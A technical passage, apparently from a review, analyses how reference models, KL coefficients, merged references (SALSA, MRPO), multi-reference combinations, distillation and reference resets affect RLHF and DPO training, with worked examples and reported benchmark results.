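Most comparisons were ties in every row except Gemma-2B on Arena-Hard. For Llama2-7B, only the Arena-Hard result is clearly different from chance. Five of the nine results across all models have p below 0.05, and four remain after dividing the threshold by nine to correct for the number of tests. SALSA was ahead in all nine, and its lead on Arena-Hard held for all three models, so luck in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

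Luck in training might explain the gap between the two models. The sign test compares the answers of two finished models, so it can't show whether a second pair, trained with new seeds, would have the same gap. Chegini and colleagues report no repeated reinforcement learning runs. They also chose β for each method by its win rate, and they don't mention using separate prompts to choose it.

### A twenty-fold difference in β

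PPO used a β of 0.2 and SALSA used 0.01. By the odds rule, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies a response's odds by about 12 at a β of 0.2, and by about 5 × 10²¹ at 0.01. The two methods would therefore have had very different targets even with the same reference. Chegini and colleagues found that, with Llama2-7B, SALSA's responses earned a higher average reward than PPO's on both MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. One would expect a higher reward from the smaller β alone, as long as training stayed stable.

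They did try PPO at a β of 0.01, and it produced gibberish, while SALSA had its best win rate at that value. They conclude that the soup sits in a wider region of good models, which lets the policy move further away safely. The theory gives little reason to expect this result. At a β of 0.01, even a difference of 15 nats between the log-odds that two references give a pair of responses is equivalent to a reward difference of only 0.15. Both references should also make gibberish extremely unlikely. The ideal policies for the two should therefore be similar, and neither should produce gibberish unless the reward model scores it too highly.

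So the difference probably arose during training. Perhaps the soup steers PPO away from bad regions early on, or perhaps the run at 0.01 was unlucky. It would help to have several runs of each method at the same β, and results for PPO at 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, since there are no published results between a cautious setting and one that failed. The appendix also calls 0.2 and 0.01 "initial" coefficients. If the training code adjusted β during training, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does, the later values may have been closer together or further apart.

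### Why a large β produced empty responses

SALSA couldn't use a large β, because responses then shrank towards zero length. Chegini and colleagues call this the KL-Hack. They explain that an empty response has no tokens on which the policy and the soup can differ, so its penalty is zero.

The starting weights help explain why SALSA is so prone to this. In ordinary PPO the penalty starts at zero, so stopping early doesn't reduce it. In SALSA the policy starts some distance from the soup. If the two differ by an average of 0.05 nats per token, a 300-token response has a penalty of 15 nats, which lowers the reward by 3 units at a β of 0.2 but only 0.15 at 0.01. At the larger β, the policy can gain more by shortening its responses than by improving them.

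The objective doesn't favour empty answers. As β grows, the optimal policy approaches the soup, which writes full responses and incurs no KL penalty. But in training, matching the soup's probabilities over many tokens and contexts is harder than shortening responses, which only requires making the end-of-response token more likely.

A policy that always stops at once still has a KL divergence from the soup of −log π_soup(end|x), where "end" is the end-of-response token. If the soup stops at once one time in 10,000, that is 9.2 nats. The penalty is zero only if the training code leaves the end token out of the sum. Counting the token would weaken the incentive to stop early but might not remove it, because 9.2 nats is still less than the 15 in the example above.

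### The mixing weight and the missing control

Chegini and colleagues also varied α for Mistral-7B, choosing the best β for each value, and compared the results with PPO on Arena-Hard. SALSA's win rate rose as α approached 0.5 and fell beyond it. At α = 1, where the other SFT model alone is the reference, the win rate was only 43.07%.

They explain the low figure by saying that the policy ends up in a low-reward region near the other SFT model. That might explain a tie with PPO, but not a loss by seven points, because on their account ordinary PPO also ends up near a single SFT model, and the two models differ only in their seed.

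On 500 prompts, a win rate of 43.07% means about 69 more losses than wins, whereas SALSA's lead at α = 0.5 was 44 wins. Changing the reference from one SFT model to a very similar one therefore had a larger effect than changing it to the soup. The other SFT model may have been worse, and if results vary this much between training runs, SALSA's gain may be partly noise. Alternatively, starting from one model and measuring the penalty from another may itself be harmful. In that case SALSA, which has a milder form of this mismatch, would do better without it.

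Starting PPO from the soup and also using it as the reference would remove the mismatch. This would take no extra compute, because SALSA builds the soup anyway. Chegini and colleagues don't report such a run. They found that the soup earned more reward than either SFT model before any PPO training, but they don't report how GPT-4-Turbo judges that untrained soup against PPO. Without these controls, we can't tell from the results whether the soup is more useful as a reference than as a starting point.

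Other evidence suggests that an averaged model makes a good starting point. When Cohere trained the coding expert for its Command A model, it averaged the models from the best two or three random seeds after supervised fine-tuning. *Command A* (2025) calls the average a "strictly superior initialisation" for further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It also reports that reinforcement learning was more stable and gave better results from a merged checkpoint, but gives no figures for the difference. For the multilingual expert, averaging across seeds helped slightly after supervised fine-tuning and not at all after preference training.

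*Balanced Actor Initialization* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a failure similar to SALSA's empty responses. When the researchers applied PPO to a model fine-tuned on another model's long chains of reasoning, its responses became much shorter within the first few steps, and its reward dropped before slowly recovering. They then averaged the reasoning model equally with an ordinary instruction-following SFT model, mixed the result with the pretrained model, and started PPO from those weights. The responses no longer collapsed, and the average score on nine benchmarks was 55.2, compared with 51.5 without merging. These models differed by much more than a random seed, so the result doesn't carry over directly to SALSA. But it shows that merged starting weights can make PPO more stable, which a study of reference models could easily mistake for an effect of the KL penalty.

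Chegini and colleagues also tried larger soups, and with Llama2-7B the win rate over PPO rose with the number of SFT models averaged. This fits the reward map, where the centre of the triangle scored highest. It also fits the explanation that a soup is just a better model, which would help wherever the developer used it. Each added model requires another round of supervised fine-tuning, so the team averaged only two in the main experiments. The gain seemed to depend on averaging the weights, since averaging two separate KL penalties did not beat PPO.

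### The claim of out-of-distribution robustness

Chegini and colleagues treat MT-Bench and Arena-Hard as out-of-distribution tests because all training used other datasets. They observe that PPO hardly improved on the SFT model on these benchmarks. They attribute this to the unfamiliar prompts, and SALSA's success to the robustness of averaged weights. The table shows how often each method beat the SFT model, counting each tie as half a win.

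| Model | Method | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | PPO | 50.63% | 50.60% | 50.65% |
| Llama2-7B | SALSA | 52.50% | 54.70% | 52.23% |
| Mistral-7B | PPO | 51.56% | 50.40% | 50.13% |
| Mistral-7B | SALSA | 55.94% | 55.70% | 51.93% |
| Gemma-2B | PPO | 51.88% | 50.51% | 53.70% |
| Gemma-2B | SALSA | 56.88% | 53.80% | 54.32% |

Unfamiliar prompts can't explain the UltraFeedback results, because those prompts come from the dataset used for the reinforcement learning. PPO still barely improved on the SFT model there with either Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B. With Mistral-7B, it won 455 comparisons and lost 450. Only Gemma-2B gained noticeably, and its PPO and SFT responses still tied on 1,580 of 1,985 prompts. A more likely explanation is that PPO with this β and amount of training changed the 7B models very little.

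Comparing SALSA with PPO is therefore nearly the same as comparing it with the SFT model. SALSA improved the model somewhat when this PPO run didn't. A PPO baseline that clearly beat its SFT model could have narrowed the gap or reversed it.

Part of the claim still holds. SALSA's average win rate over PPO was about 54% on each of the two outside benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, and 51% on UltraFeedback. Its share of wins is still larger on the outside benchmarks when ties are left out, as Wortsman and colleagues' results with unfamiliar images would suggest. But the outside benchmarks consist of ordinary requests that a chat assistant should expect, and they differ from UltraFeedback in difficulty as well as in origin. A test of robustness would have to show that SALSA's performance drops less than PPO's as prompts move further from the training data, and these three benchmarks can't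 show that because they differ in several ways at once.

### Merged references since 2025

Later work with merged references has mostly averaged the policy's own past versions, which have already learned something from the reward. The clearest test is *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026). It trained Llama3.2-3B with three rounds of DPO on Anthropic's data, generating and scoring new response pairs between rounds and deliberately reversing 10% of the labels. Each round would usually take the previous round's policy as its reference. *TPMM-DPO* instead used an average of the SFT model and all the policies so far, with either equal weights or weights fitted to the preference pairs. The table gives win rates over the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano. The last column is for UltraFeedback prompts, which were not used in training.

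| Reference | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 3, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | 61.5% | 59.7% | 51.1% |
| Equal-weight average | 62.4% | 63.7% | 57.2% |
| Average with fitted weights | 62.9% | 68.4% | 58.7% |

With the usual reference, the third round made the model worse, particularly on the outside prompts. Both averages prevented this. The fitted average also won with no labels reversed, by 70.8% to 63.9%, so resistance to wrong labels doesn't fully explain its advantage. Without a term that spreads the weight across checkpoints, the fitting put nearly all of it on one checkpoint and the win rate fell to 63.0%.

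These margins are larger than SALSA's, but averaging may not explain them. The average includes the SFT model and the early policies, so it keeps the new policy closer to where training began. Fu and Xue don't report a run that kept the SFT model as the reference for all three rounds. If such a run also avoided the decline, the benefit would come from using an older reference, not from averaging.

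Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GTR-Turbo*, used a similar average with PPO for agents that see images and act over many steps. One task was a card game in which the agent reads the cards and builds a formula equal to 24. After each update, they merged all earlier policies, and a penalty drew the agent's written reasoning towards the merged model. The starting model solved 22.0% of games. Plain PPO reduced this to 3.5%, while PPO with the merged reference reached 53.5%. With the frozen starting model as the reference, the agent didn't improve steadily.

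This is stronger evidence for a merged reference than SALSA's, but it concerns a different kind of merged reference. The merged model was better at the game than the current policy, so the penalty pulled the policy towards better play. A soup of SFT models, like SALSA's, contains no information about the reward. Wei and colleagues also expect the method to fail when the starting model succeeds less than about 5% of the time, because there is then little to learn from the early policies.

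Merging the models with TIES worked better than plain averaging, though both worked. TIES discards small weight changes and, where models changed a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total.

Their penalty had the opposite weakness to SALSA's. They divided each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, and the estimate sometimes became more and more negative during training, which rewarded the policy for moving away from the merged model. Dividing by length is one possible cause, because the result is no longer a true divergence and can average below zero. Suppose the reference produces a 1-token and a 10-token response equally often, and the policy produces the longer one 90% of the time. The true divergence is 0.37 nats, but the average after dividing by length is −0.11. Setting negative values to zero worked best of the fixes they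 tried.

Other developers make a soup after training and use it as the finished model. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model whose final weights are an average of its SFT and preference-trained checkpoints. *Souper-Model* (2025) picks the best model for each category of a benchmark and averages them with unequal weights, which gave the best results at the time on a function-calling benchmark.

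Developers have reason to be cautious about building a reference from such specialists instead of from near-identical SFT models. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) merged models trained separately for mathematics, coding and following instructions. With TIES, the merged SFT models lost between 17.7% and 35.6% on instruction-following, depending on the base model. For models trained with reinforcement learning, the change ranged from a loss of 4.6% to a gain of 0.4%. A soup of specialist SFT models could therefore be a worse reference than one of its members. A developer can check this with little compute by testing the soup before training begins.

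## Combining the probabilities of several reference models

Averaging weights requires models with the same architecture, and it works reliably only when they share their pretraining. A developer who wants to draw on models from different families can keep them as separate networks and combine the probabilities they give to each response. The most direct way is to charge the policy a KL penalty for each one:

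E[r(x, y)] − β Σ α_k KL(π, π_k),

where π_1 to π_K are the references and the weights α_k add up to 1. This turns out to be an ordinary KL penalty with a single reference, which is a kind of mean of the K distributions. Other methods lead to other means, and these differ greatly when the references disagree. Experiments so far give little reason to prefer several references to one.

### The equivalent single reference

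For a single prompt, the sum of penalties is the average, over the policy's responses, of

log π(y) − Σ α_k log π_k(y).

The second term is the logarithm of G(y), the weighted geometric mean of the references' probabilities for y. Let F be the sum of G(y) over all responses. F is at most 1, and π_geo = G/F is a proper probability distribution. Substituting it gives

Σ α_k KL(π, π_k) = KL(π, π_geo) − log F.

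F depends only on the references, so training can't change the last term. The odds rule therefore still applies, with π_geo as the reference. Under π_geo, the log-odds between two responses are the weighted average of the individual references' log-odds.

Forward KLs lead to a different mean, the arithmetic mean π_avg = Σ α_k π_k. The policy appears in Σ α_k KL(π_k, π) only through −log π(y), averaged over responses from the references. Choosing a reference with probability α_k and drawing a response from it is the same as drawing from π_avg, so the sum is KL(π_avg, π) plus a constant. The optimal policy is therefore proportional to π_avg(y)/(Λ − r(y)), the same formula as for a single forward KL.

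Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, credit Aminian and colleagues (2025) with the first exact solution for reverse KLs. An earlier method had avoided the problem. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, judged an exact solution too difficult and used Jensen's inequality to replace the penalty with a larger one:

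Σ α_k log(π/π_k) ≤ log Σ α_k π/π_k.

Reward minus the larger penalty is a lower bound on the original objective. The policy that maximises this bound is again a tilted reference, now with the weighted harmonic mean, 1/Σ(α_k/π_k), as the reference. Its values don't sum to 1, but this doesn't matter because the optimal policy is rescaled to sum to 1 anyway.

The table combines two references with equal weights and rescales each mean to add up to 1.

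| Response | Reference A | Reference B | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Second | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.395 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

For the geometric mean, the square roots of the products are 0.245, 0.395 and 0.071. They add up to F = 0.711, and dividing each by F gives the column in the table. The second response gains most because both references give it a fairly high probability. If a developer used each mean as the reference for an ordinary reverse KL with β = 0.1, the third response's reward would have to exceed the second's by 0.04, 0.17 or 0.30, respectively, for the two to become equally likely.

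Real responses are much longer, and Le and colleagues note that models from different families can give the same text log-probabilities that differ by hundreds of nats. Suppose two references give a response log-probabilities of −100 and −200. Before any rescaling, the log of the arithmetic mean is −100.7, that of the geometric mean is −150, and that of the harmonic mean is −199.3. The arithmetic mean practically equals the higher probability and the harmonic mean the lower one, so only the geometric mean depends noticeably on both. The harmonic formula overstates the penalty for this response by 49 nats, which makes the lower bound a poor approximation here.

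### Intersection and union

If one reference model gives a response zero probability, the geometric and harmonic means do too, whatever probability the other models give it. The policy can then produce only responses to which every reference model gives nonzero probability (the intersection of their supports). With the arithmetic mean, it can produce any response to which at least one model gives nonzero probability (the union).

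Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have a similar effect. If reference A gave the third response a probability of one in a million, and the second response's probability were adjusted to keep the total at 100%, the arithmetic mean would still give the third response 25%. The geometric mean would give it 0.11%, and the harmonic mean 0.00035%.

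A developer would want the intersection (the geometric mean) when each reference rules out something undesirable, such as when one is trained to refuse dangerous requests and another writes fluently. The union (the arithmetic mean) is better when the references have different strengths, such as French and programming. A geometric mean would lower the probability of correct programs because the French model is poor at code. However, the union also preserves each model's faults. If one reference often repeats the same sentence, the arithmetic mean gives such text a substantial probability too.

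The two means also differ in coverage, which measures how far a policy's probabilities can exceed the reference's. Suppose a policy has a coverage coefficient of 100 with respect to one reference and a million with respect to another. With equal weights, its coefficient is at most 200 for the arithmetic mean, because that mean is never less than half of either reference's probability. For the geometric mean, the general bound is 10,000. Combining a good reference with a poor one at equal weights can therefore at most double the coefficient under the arithmetic mean, but can increase it much more under the geometric mean.

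### How much data the theory requires

Aminian and colleagues also prove how fast the trained policy improves with the number of comparisons, n. With reverse KLs, its shortfall on the full objective, reward minus penalty, shrinks as 1/n, the same rate that Zhao and colleagues proved for a single reference. Its shortfall in reward alone shrinks as 1/√n. With forward KLs, both shortfalls shrink as 1/√n, but for reward alone this requires β to fall as 1/n.

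These rates assume that rewards have a known upper limit R, that the combined reference covers the policies near it, and that the compared responses come from the combined reference. The last condition rules out most public datasets. A developer can easily meet it for the arithmetic mean by picking a reference at random for each response and sampling the whole response from it. Sampling from π_geo is harder because F is a sum over all possible responses.

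The 1/n bound grows quickly with the reward limit R because it contains a factor of R² exp(4R). With R = 1, β = 0.1, perfect coverage, about 1,100 candidate reward functions and a 5% chance of failure, about seven million comparisons are needed to guarantee a shortfall below 0.1. With R = 2, about 218 times as many are needed. The bounds are therefore useful for comparing rates, but not for deciding how much data to collect.

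Wu and Echarghaoui say that Aminian and colleagues used only two references in their experiments, so they didn't test how the method behaves with more.

### Le and colleagues' experiments with two and three references

MRPO, which Le and colleagues built on the harmonic mean, is ordinary DPO with the combined reference in place of the single one. The policy starts as a copy of the first reference. Each reference's weight for a pair of responses is proportional to the size of its log-odds between them, so the reference that most strongly favours one response counts most, whether or not that response is the better one.

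Training was unstable without clipping, which keeps the other references' log-probabilities within a few per cent of the first reference's. If the first reference gives a response a log-probability of −200 and the range is 5%, the second's is clipped to between −210 and −190. With equal weights, the log of the harmonic mean is then between −209.3 and −199.3, so the second reference can lower the combined probability much more than it can raise it.

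With Llama-2-7B as the first reference and a Mistral-7B model as the second, accuracy on a small dataset of mathematics questions was 61% with clipping and 45% without it. DPO reached 54%. When the second reference was another version of Llama, training was stable without clipping, but the best accuracy was only 56%.

Across six preference datasets, MRPO's accuracy was 0.2 to 6.5 percentage points higher than DPO's. The gain was always larger when Mistral was added as a second reference to Llama than when Llama was added to Mistral, which Le and colleagues attribute to Mistral being the stronger model. But this accuracy is the share of pairs that the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), ranks correctly, and each method used its own reference as π_ref. A second reference can therefore change the score without changing the policy's outputs.

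Benchmarks that test the trained model itself are better evidence. The table gives the average score on six of them after training on UltraFeedback.

| Starting model | DPO | MRPO, two references | MRPO, three references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.0 | 65.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4 | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 54.0 | Not reported | 55.3 |

These gains are small and come mostly from one or two benchmarks. Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53.7 with DPO to 60.5 with three references, while its average on the other five benchmarks stayed the same. Most of Llama's gain came from TruthfulQA. The average rose only from 39.2 to 39.4 when the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama was the starting model and Mistral was the second reference.

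The experiments also don't include a run with the second model as the only reference. Liu and colleagues had improved Mistral-7B by four points on a chat benchmark just by replacing its reference with a stronger one. Some of MRPO's gains could likewise come from a better reference rather than from combining two.

### Single references against combinations of seven

Wu and Echarghaoui made that comparison by training Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO, first using each of seven references in turn and then using several methods that combine all seven. The references came from five model families and had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They measured how often the policy gave the preferred response the higher log-probability per token, a measure that doesn't depend on the reference.

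On SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, six of the seven references, each used alone in DPO, beat every combination. On UltraFeedback, only one combination had a higher average than those six, and its lead was within the variation between runs. Le and colleagues' original weighting failed on UltraFeedback, with numerical errors by the fifth batch.

The seventh reference, Microsoft's Phi-3-Medium, contributed to the failures because it was the most confident of the seven and often wrong. Methods that weight references by confidence therefore gave it most of the influence. Weighting references by accuracy on held-out pairs worked best, partly because it kept the weights nearly equal.

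Wu and Echarghaoui also criticise Le and colleagues for setting the weights from the same labelled pair that the loss uses. That objection is too strong, because swapping the labels doesn't change the size of the log-odds. A better objection is that the weights change from pair to pair, so the training run as a whole has no single reference distribution.

They found that averaging the DPO losses for the separate references worked at least as well as the harmonic mean, while Le and colleagues had found the opposite. A single outlier among many references could explain the disagreement. Suppose six references assign two responses equal probability, and the seventh assigns the preferred response a log-probability 200 nats lower than the other's. The table gives the weight of this pair in training when the policy assigns the two responses equal probability, the references are weighted equally,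 and β = 0.1.

| How the references are combined | Reference's log-odds | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | −0.15 | 0.50 |
| Average of separate DPO losses | 0 for six, −200 for one | 0.43 |
| Geometric mean | −29 | 0.05 |
| Harmonic mean | −198 | 0.000000003 |

With the harmonic mean, one of seven reference models can remove nearly all of the total weight, compared with at most a seventh when each model has a separate loss. Wu and Echarghaoui divided log-probabilities by response length, which makes the differences between the models' values much smaller, so the effect in their runs was probably less extreme.

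They conclude that a reference is mainly a check on grammar and coherence, and that one is enough. This goes further than their evidence supports. The policy was very small, each run had only 100 or 200 updates, and they didn't tune β fully. Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers. Still, theirs is the only one of these studies to test more than three references, and it found no consistent benefit from combining them.

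### SALSA's test of two KL penalties

Chegini and colleagues' method, SALSA, averages the weights of two SFT models and uses the result as the reference. They also tried keeping the two models separate, training Mistral-7B using PPO with a KL penalty for each model, each with a coefficient of β/2. The resulting model won 69 and lost 85 of 494 comparisons with ordinary PPO on one benchmark, and won 20 and lost 29 of 160 on the other. Counting ties as half a win, these are win rates of 48.4% and 47.2%. Neither differs clearly from chance, so the test doesn't show that this approach is better or worse than PPO.

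The identity for reverse KLs implies that this run had a single reference, the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. Averaging the models' weights instead creates a third network with its own probabilities. For SFT models as similar as these, that network's odds between tokens should also be close to the geometric mean of the two models' odds, so one might expect the two methods to give similar results.

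They still differ in one respect, which becomes clear token by token. Let g be the geometric mean of the two models' next-token distributions, rescaled to add up to 1, and let F_t be the sum before rescaling. The average of the two log-ratios for a token is

log(π/g) − log F_t.

F_t isn't constant, because it depends on the text the policy has generated so far. −log F_t is zero where the two reference models agree and positive where they disagree, so using two KL penalties adds a penalty for disagreement between the references. If this extra penalty averages 0.01 nats per token, it adds up to 3 nats over a 300-token response, even if the policy matches g exactly. The policy can reduce it by generating shorter responses or by keeping to text on which the references agree. A KL penalty against a single merged network doesn't include this extra term.

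The averaged network can also be better than either of the networks it averages, as SALSA's reward measurements suggest, because a network's output isn't exactly linear in its weights. Either difference could explain why SALSA beat PPO and the two-penalty method didn't, but so could the choice of β. PPO and SALSA needed values of β that differed by a factor of twenty, and Chegini and colleagues don't report which value they used with two penalties.

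### Memory, computing time and tokenisers

With K references, PPO needs K forward passes over every response, and the models must either stay in memory or be loaded in turn. Wu and Echarghaoui used seven references with about 44 billion parameters in total, which take up 88 gigabytes at 16 bits each, compared with one gigabyte for the policy. They avoided most of this memory use and computation by computing the references' log-probabilities before training. PPO can't do this because the policy generates new responses throughout training.

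The reference models need to use the same tokenizer only if the method combines their probabilities token by token. DPO uses the probabilities of whole responses, so Le and colleagues could mix Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. PPO implementations usually apply the KL penalty at each token. A developer could instead apply the total penalty at the end of the response, but the training signal would no longer distinguish the tokens that caused it.

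### When the KL target is a teacher

Without a reward, the KL-regularised objective is −β KL(π, π_ref), and the best policy is a copy of the reference. Researchers use this objective in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes responses and a teacher model scores each token. The calculation is the same as for a KL penalty, but its purpose is to change the student.

The effect of a KL penalty depends on where the policy starts and on the size of β. If the policy starts as a copy of the target, the penalty can only resist changes that the reward produces. If the target is a better model, the penalty pulls the policy towards better responses from the first step, but β must be large enough for this to have much effect. If the target gives one response a log-probability 10 nats higher than another, this is equivalent to a reward difference of 0.2 at β = 0.02 and 10 at β = 1.

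Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that distillation can also contain a reference that has no effect. For a teacher π_T and any reference,

−KL(π, π_T) = E[log(π_T/π_ref)] − KL(π, π_ref).

The right-hand side is KL-regularised reinforcement learning with β = 1, in which the reward is the log-ratio of teacher to reference. Since π_ref cancels out, the developer can choose any model. The choice starts to matter when the reward is multiplied by a factor λ other than 1. The optimal policy is then proportional to

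π_T^λ × π_ref^(1−λ).

For λ between 0 and 1, this is the weighted geometric mean of the teacher and the reference. When λ is above 1, the reference's exponent is negative, so the student moves past the teacher, away from the reference. In the three-response example, with A as the reference and B as the teacher, λ = 0.5 gives the geometric mean, (0.34, 0.56, 0.10). λ = 1 reproduces B, and λ = 1.25 gives (0.04, 0.22, 0.74). The third response gains probability because the teacher assigns it a much higher probability than the reference does.

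Yang and colleagues tested this with several teachers, each a copy of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning on a different domain, such as mathematics or programming. They then distilled the teachers back into the original model, which was also the reference. With λ above 1, the student outperformed all its teachers in their own domains, and no other method they tried did so consistently. The teacher-to-reference ratio isolates what reinforcement learning changed in each teacher, and a larger λ exaggerates that change.

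They chose the reference by the same reasoning when the teacher was a larger model. If the reference is the small student, the ratio also reflects differences in size and pretraining between the two models. Using the version of the teacher from before reinforcement learning removes these differences from the ratio, and it improved the student further. But this requires access to that version and takes more computing time, because the reference is as large as the teacher.

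*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) extends distillation to several tasks by routing instead of averaging the teachers' probabilities, so the student doesn't have to compromise between teachers with different skills. If every teacher scored every response and the developer added up the reverse KLs, the student would approach the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities, with the same problem as the French and programming models.

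A teacher much stronger than the student isn't always easier to learn from. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) combined several specialist teachers in a student with 1.7 billion parameters. When the teachers were the same size as the student, all four methods tested recovered at least 94.7% of the teachers' performance in their own domains. The table compares two of the methods on one group of teachers with 8 billion parameters each.

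| Method | Teachers' performance recovered | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.3% | 14.8 points |
| On-policy distillation | 73.3% | 3.3 points |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student on examples, including ones it would never have written. In on-policy distillation, the teacher can only score responses the student already produces, so a skill that never appears in them gets no direct reinforcement. That restriction may also be why the student lost so much less elsewhere.

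## Replacing the reference during training

A policy trained against a fixed reference eventually reaches a point where the added KL penalty would outweigh any further gain in reward. To continue training, a developer can replace the reference with a copy of the current policy. This reference reset returns the penalty to zero, so the policy can start changing again. Other methods gradually update the reference towards the policy, or penalise distance from both the initial model and the current one. In published tests these methods usually outperform a fixed reference, but some of the gains are hard to attribute to the reference. According to the simplest theory, resets should offer nothing that a smaller β would not.

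### What a reset does in theory

Suppose that training reaches the optimum of each round before the next reset. The first round ends at the reward-tilted reference, π₁ ∝ π_ref exp(r/β). The second round starts from π₁ as its reference, so it ends at π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r/β), which is proportional to π_ref exp(2r/β). After i rounds,

π_i(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(i r(x, y)/β).

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that i rounds with coefficient β, each using the previous round's optimum as its reference, reach the same optimum as a single round against the first reference with coefficient β/i. In the earlier example, the first reference gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2. One round at β = 1 changes these to 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, and a second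 changes them to 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, which is exactly the optimum of one round at β = 0.5.

The first reference therefore keeps its influence. However many resets there are, two responses with equal rewards keep the odds that it gave them.

The equivalence holds only for the reverse KL. Suppose a prompt has two responses with rewards 0 and 1, and the first reference gives each a probability of 50%. With a forward KL penalty, five rounds at β = 1 raise the better response's probability to 97.9%, while a single round at β = 0.2 raises it only to 91.0%. GRPO's usual K3 penalty behaves like a forward KL penalty, so resets in GRPO may move the policy somewhat further than the β/i rule predicts.

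### Resets and smaller coefficients in summarisation

On the Reddit summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues compared resetting the reference model with keeping it fixed. In place of human judges, they used an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. It labelled the comparisons used to train a new reward model and also judged the finished policies, so the researchers could measure true reward as well as proxy reward. In the reset runs, they replaced the reference every 200 steps. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model rated above the dataset's reference summaries.

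| Method | Pythia-1B | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets improved scores by 16 points for the smaller model in each family and by 8 for Pythia-2.8B, but did not improve them for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With resets, Pythia-1B scored higher than a Pythia-2.8B trained against a fixed reference.

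The researchers tuned β separately for each method. For Pythia-1B, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with the fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. These ranges differ by roughly the factor expected from the β/i rule for five or six rounds. They then tested the rule directly by comparing a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3. After 1,200 steps the two runs had similar proxy rewards, as expected from the rule, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. With the fixed reference, no β they tried gave as high a gold reward at the same KL divergence from the initial model.

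Another run kept the first reference but lowered β on a schedule, using β/i in round i so that each round's optimal policy was the same as with resets. It did better than a constant β but worse than resets. The benefit of resets must therefore come from the path that training takes, not from the optimal policy. Many policies can earn about the same proxy reward without reaching the optimum. A reset keeps the policy close to the one found in the last round, while lowering β only weakens the penalty for moving away from the first reference.

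The K3 estimate may also contribute. Its gradient contains the ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's, which can become very large for some tokens when the two models differ greatly. A reset returns every ratio to 1, so the penalty's gradient should be less noisy afterwards. An experiment with a reverse-KL estimate could test this.

### Flat optima as an explanation

Ackermann and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the shape of the reward around the policy. When the policy's weights change slightly, the average reward falls steeply at a sharp maximum but hardly changes at a flat one. They argue that a reward model's errors are often narrow spikes, where a small change in a response raises the score by a large and undeserved amount. A policy at a flat maximum is less likely to be on such a spike. If training continues after the reward has levelled off, gradient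 descent tends to move the policy towards flatter regions, and a reset then lets the next round start from there.

They followed one Pythia-1B run to check this. At intervals they made 32 random changes to the weights and recorded the largest drop in reward as a measure of sharpness. They also had the gold model label fresh pairs of responses, to see how well the trained reward model still predicted the gold model's preferences. At the start of each round the gradients grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradients shrank, and the sharpness and the reward model's error fell too. Longer rounds also gave a better trade-off between gold reward and divergence, though rounds of 400 steps needed too much compute to use throughout.

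The mathematical argument behind the account assumes that actions are points in a continuous space, that the policy is a Gaussian distribution over them, and that the true reward changes smoothly between neighbouring points. Text has no obvious measure of distance between responses, and changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The argument also covers only spikes. If a reward model overrates a broad class of responses, such as long ones, a flat maximum could lie among the overrated responses.

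A second set of experiments used AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, with GPT-4.1-Nano supplying the preferences and judging the results. These experiments added gradient regularisation, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective to steer training directly towards flat regions. In these runs it replaced the KL penalty. The scores are percentage win rates against the dataset's own responses.

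| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Resets were no better than a fixed reference overall. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers ran the whole pipeline three times, including new SFT and reward models. The fixed reference scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, and resets scored 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%, so the averages were almost the same. Resets scored higher only in the run with the most accurate reward model. If resets worked mainly by protecting against the reward model's errors, they should have helped most when the reward model was weak.

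These runs may have been too short for a fair test. They lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps and often stopped early, so a policy trained in 200-step rounds would have gone through only a few resets.

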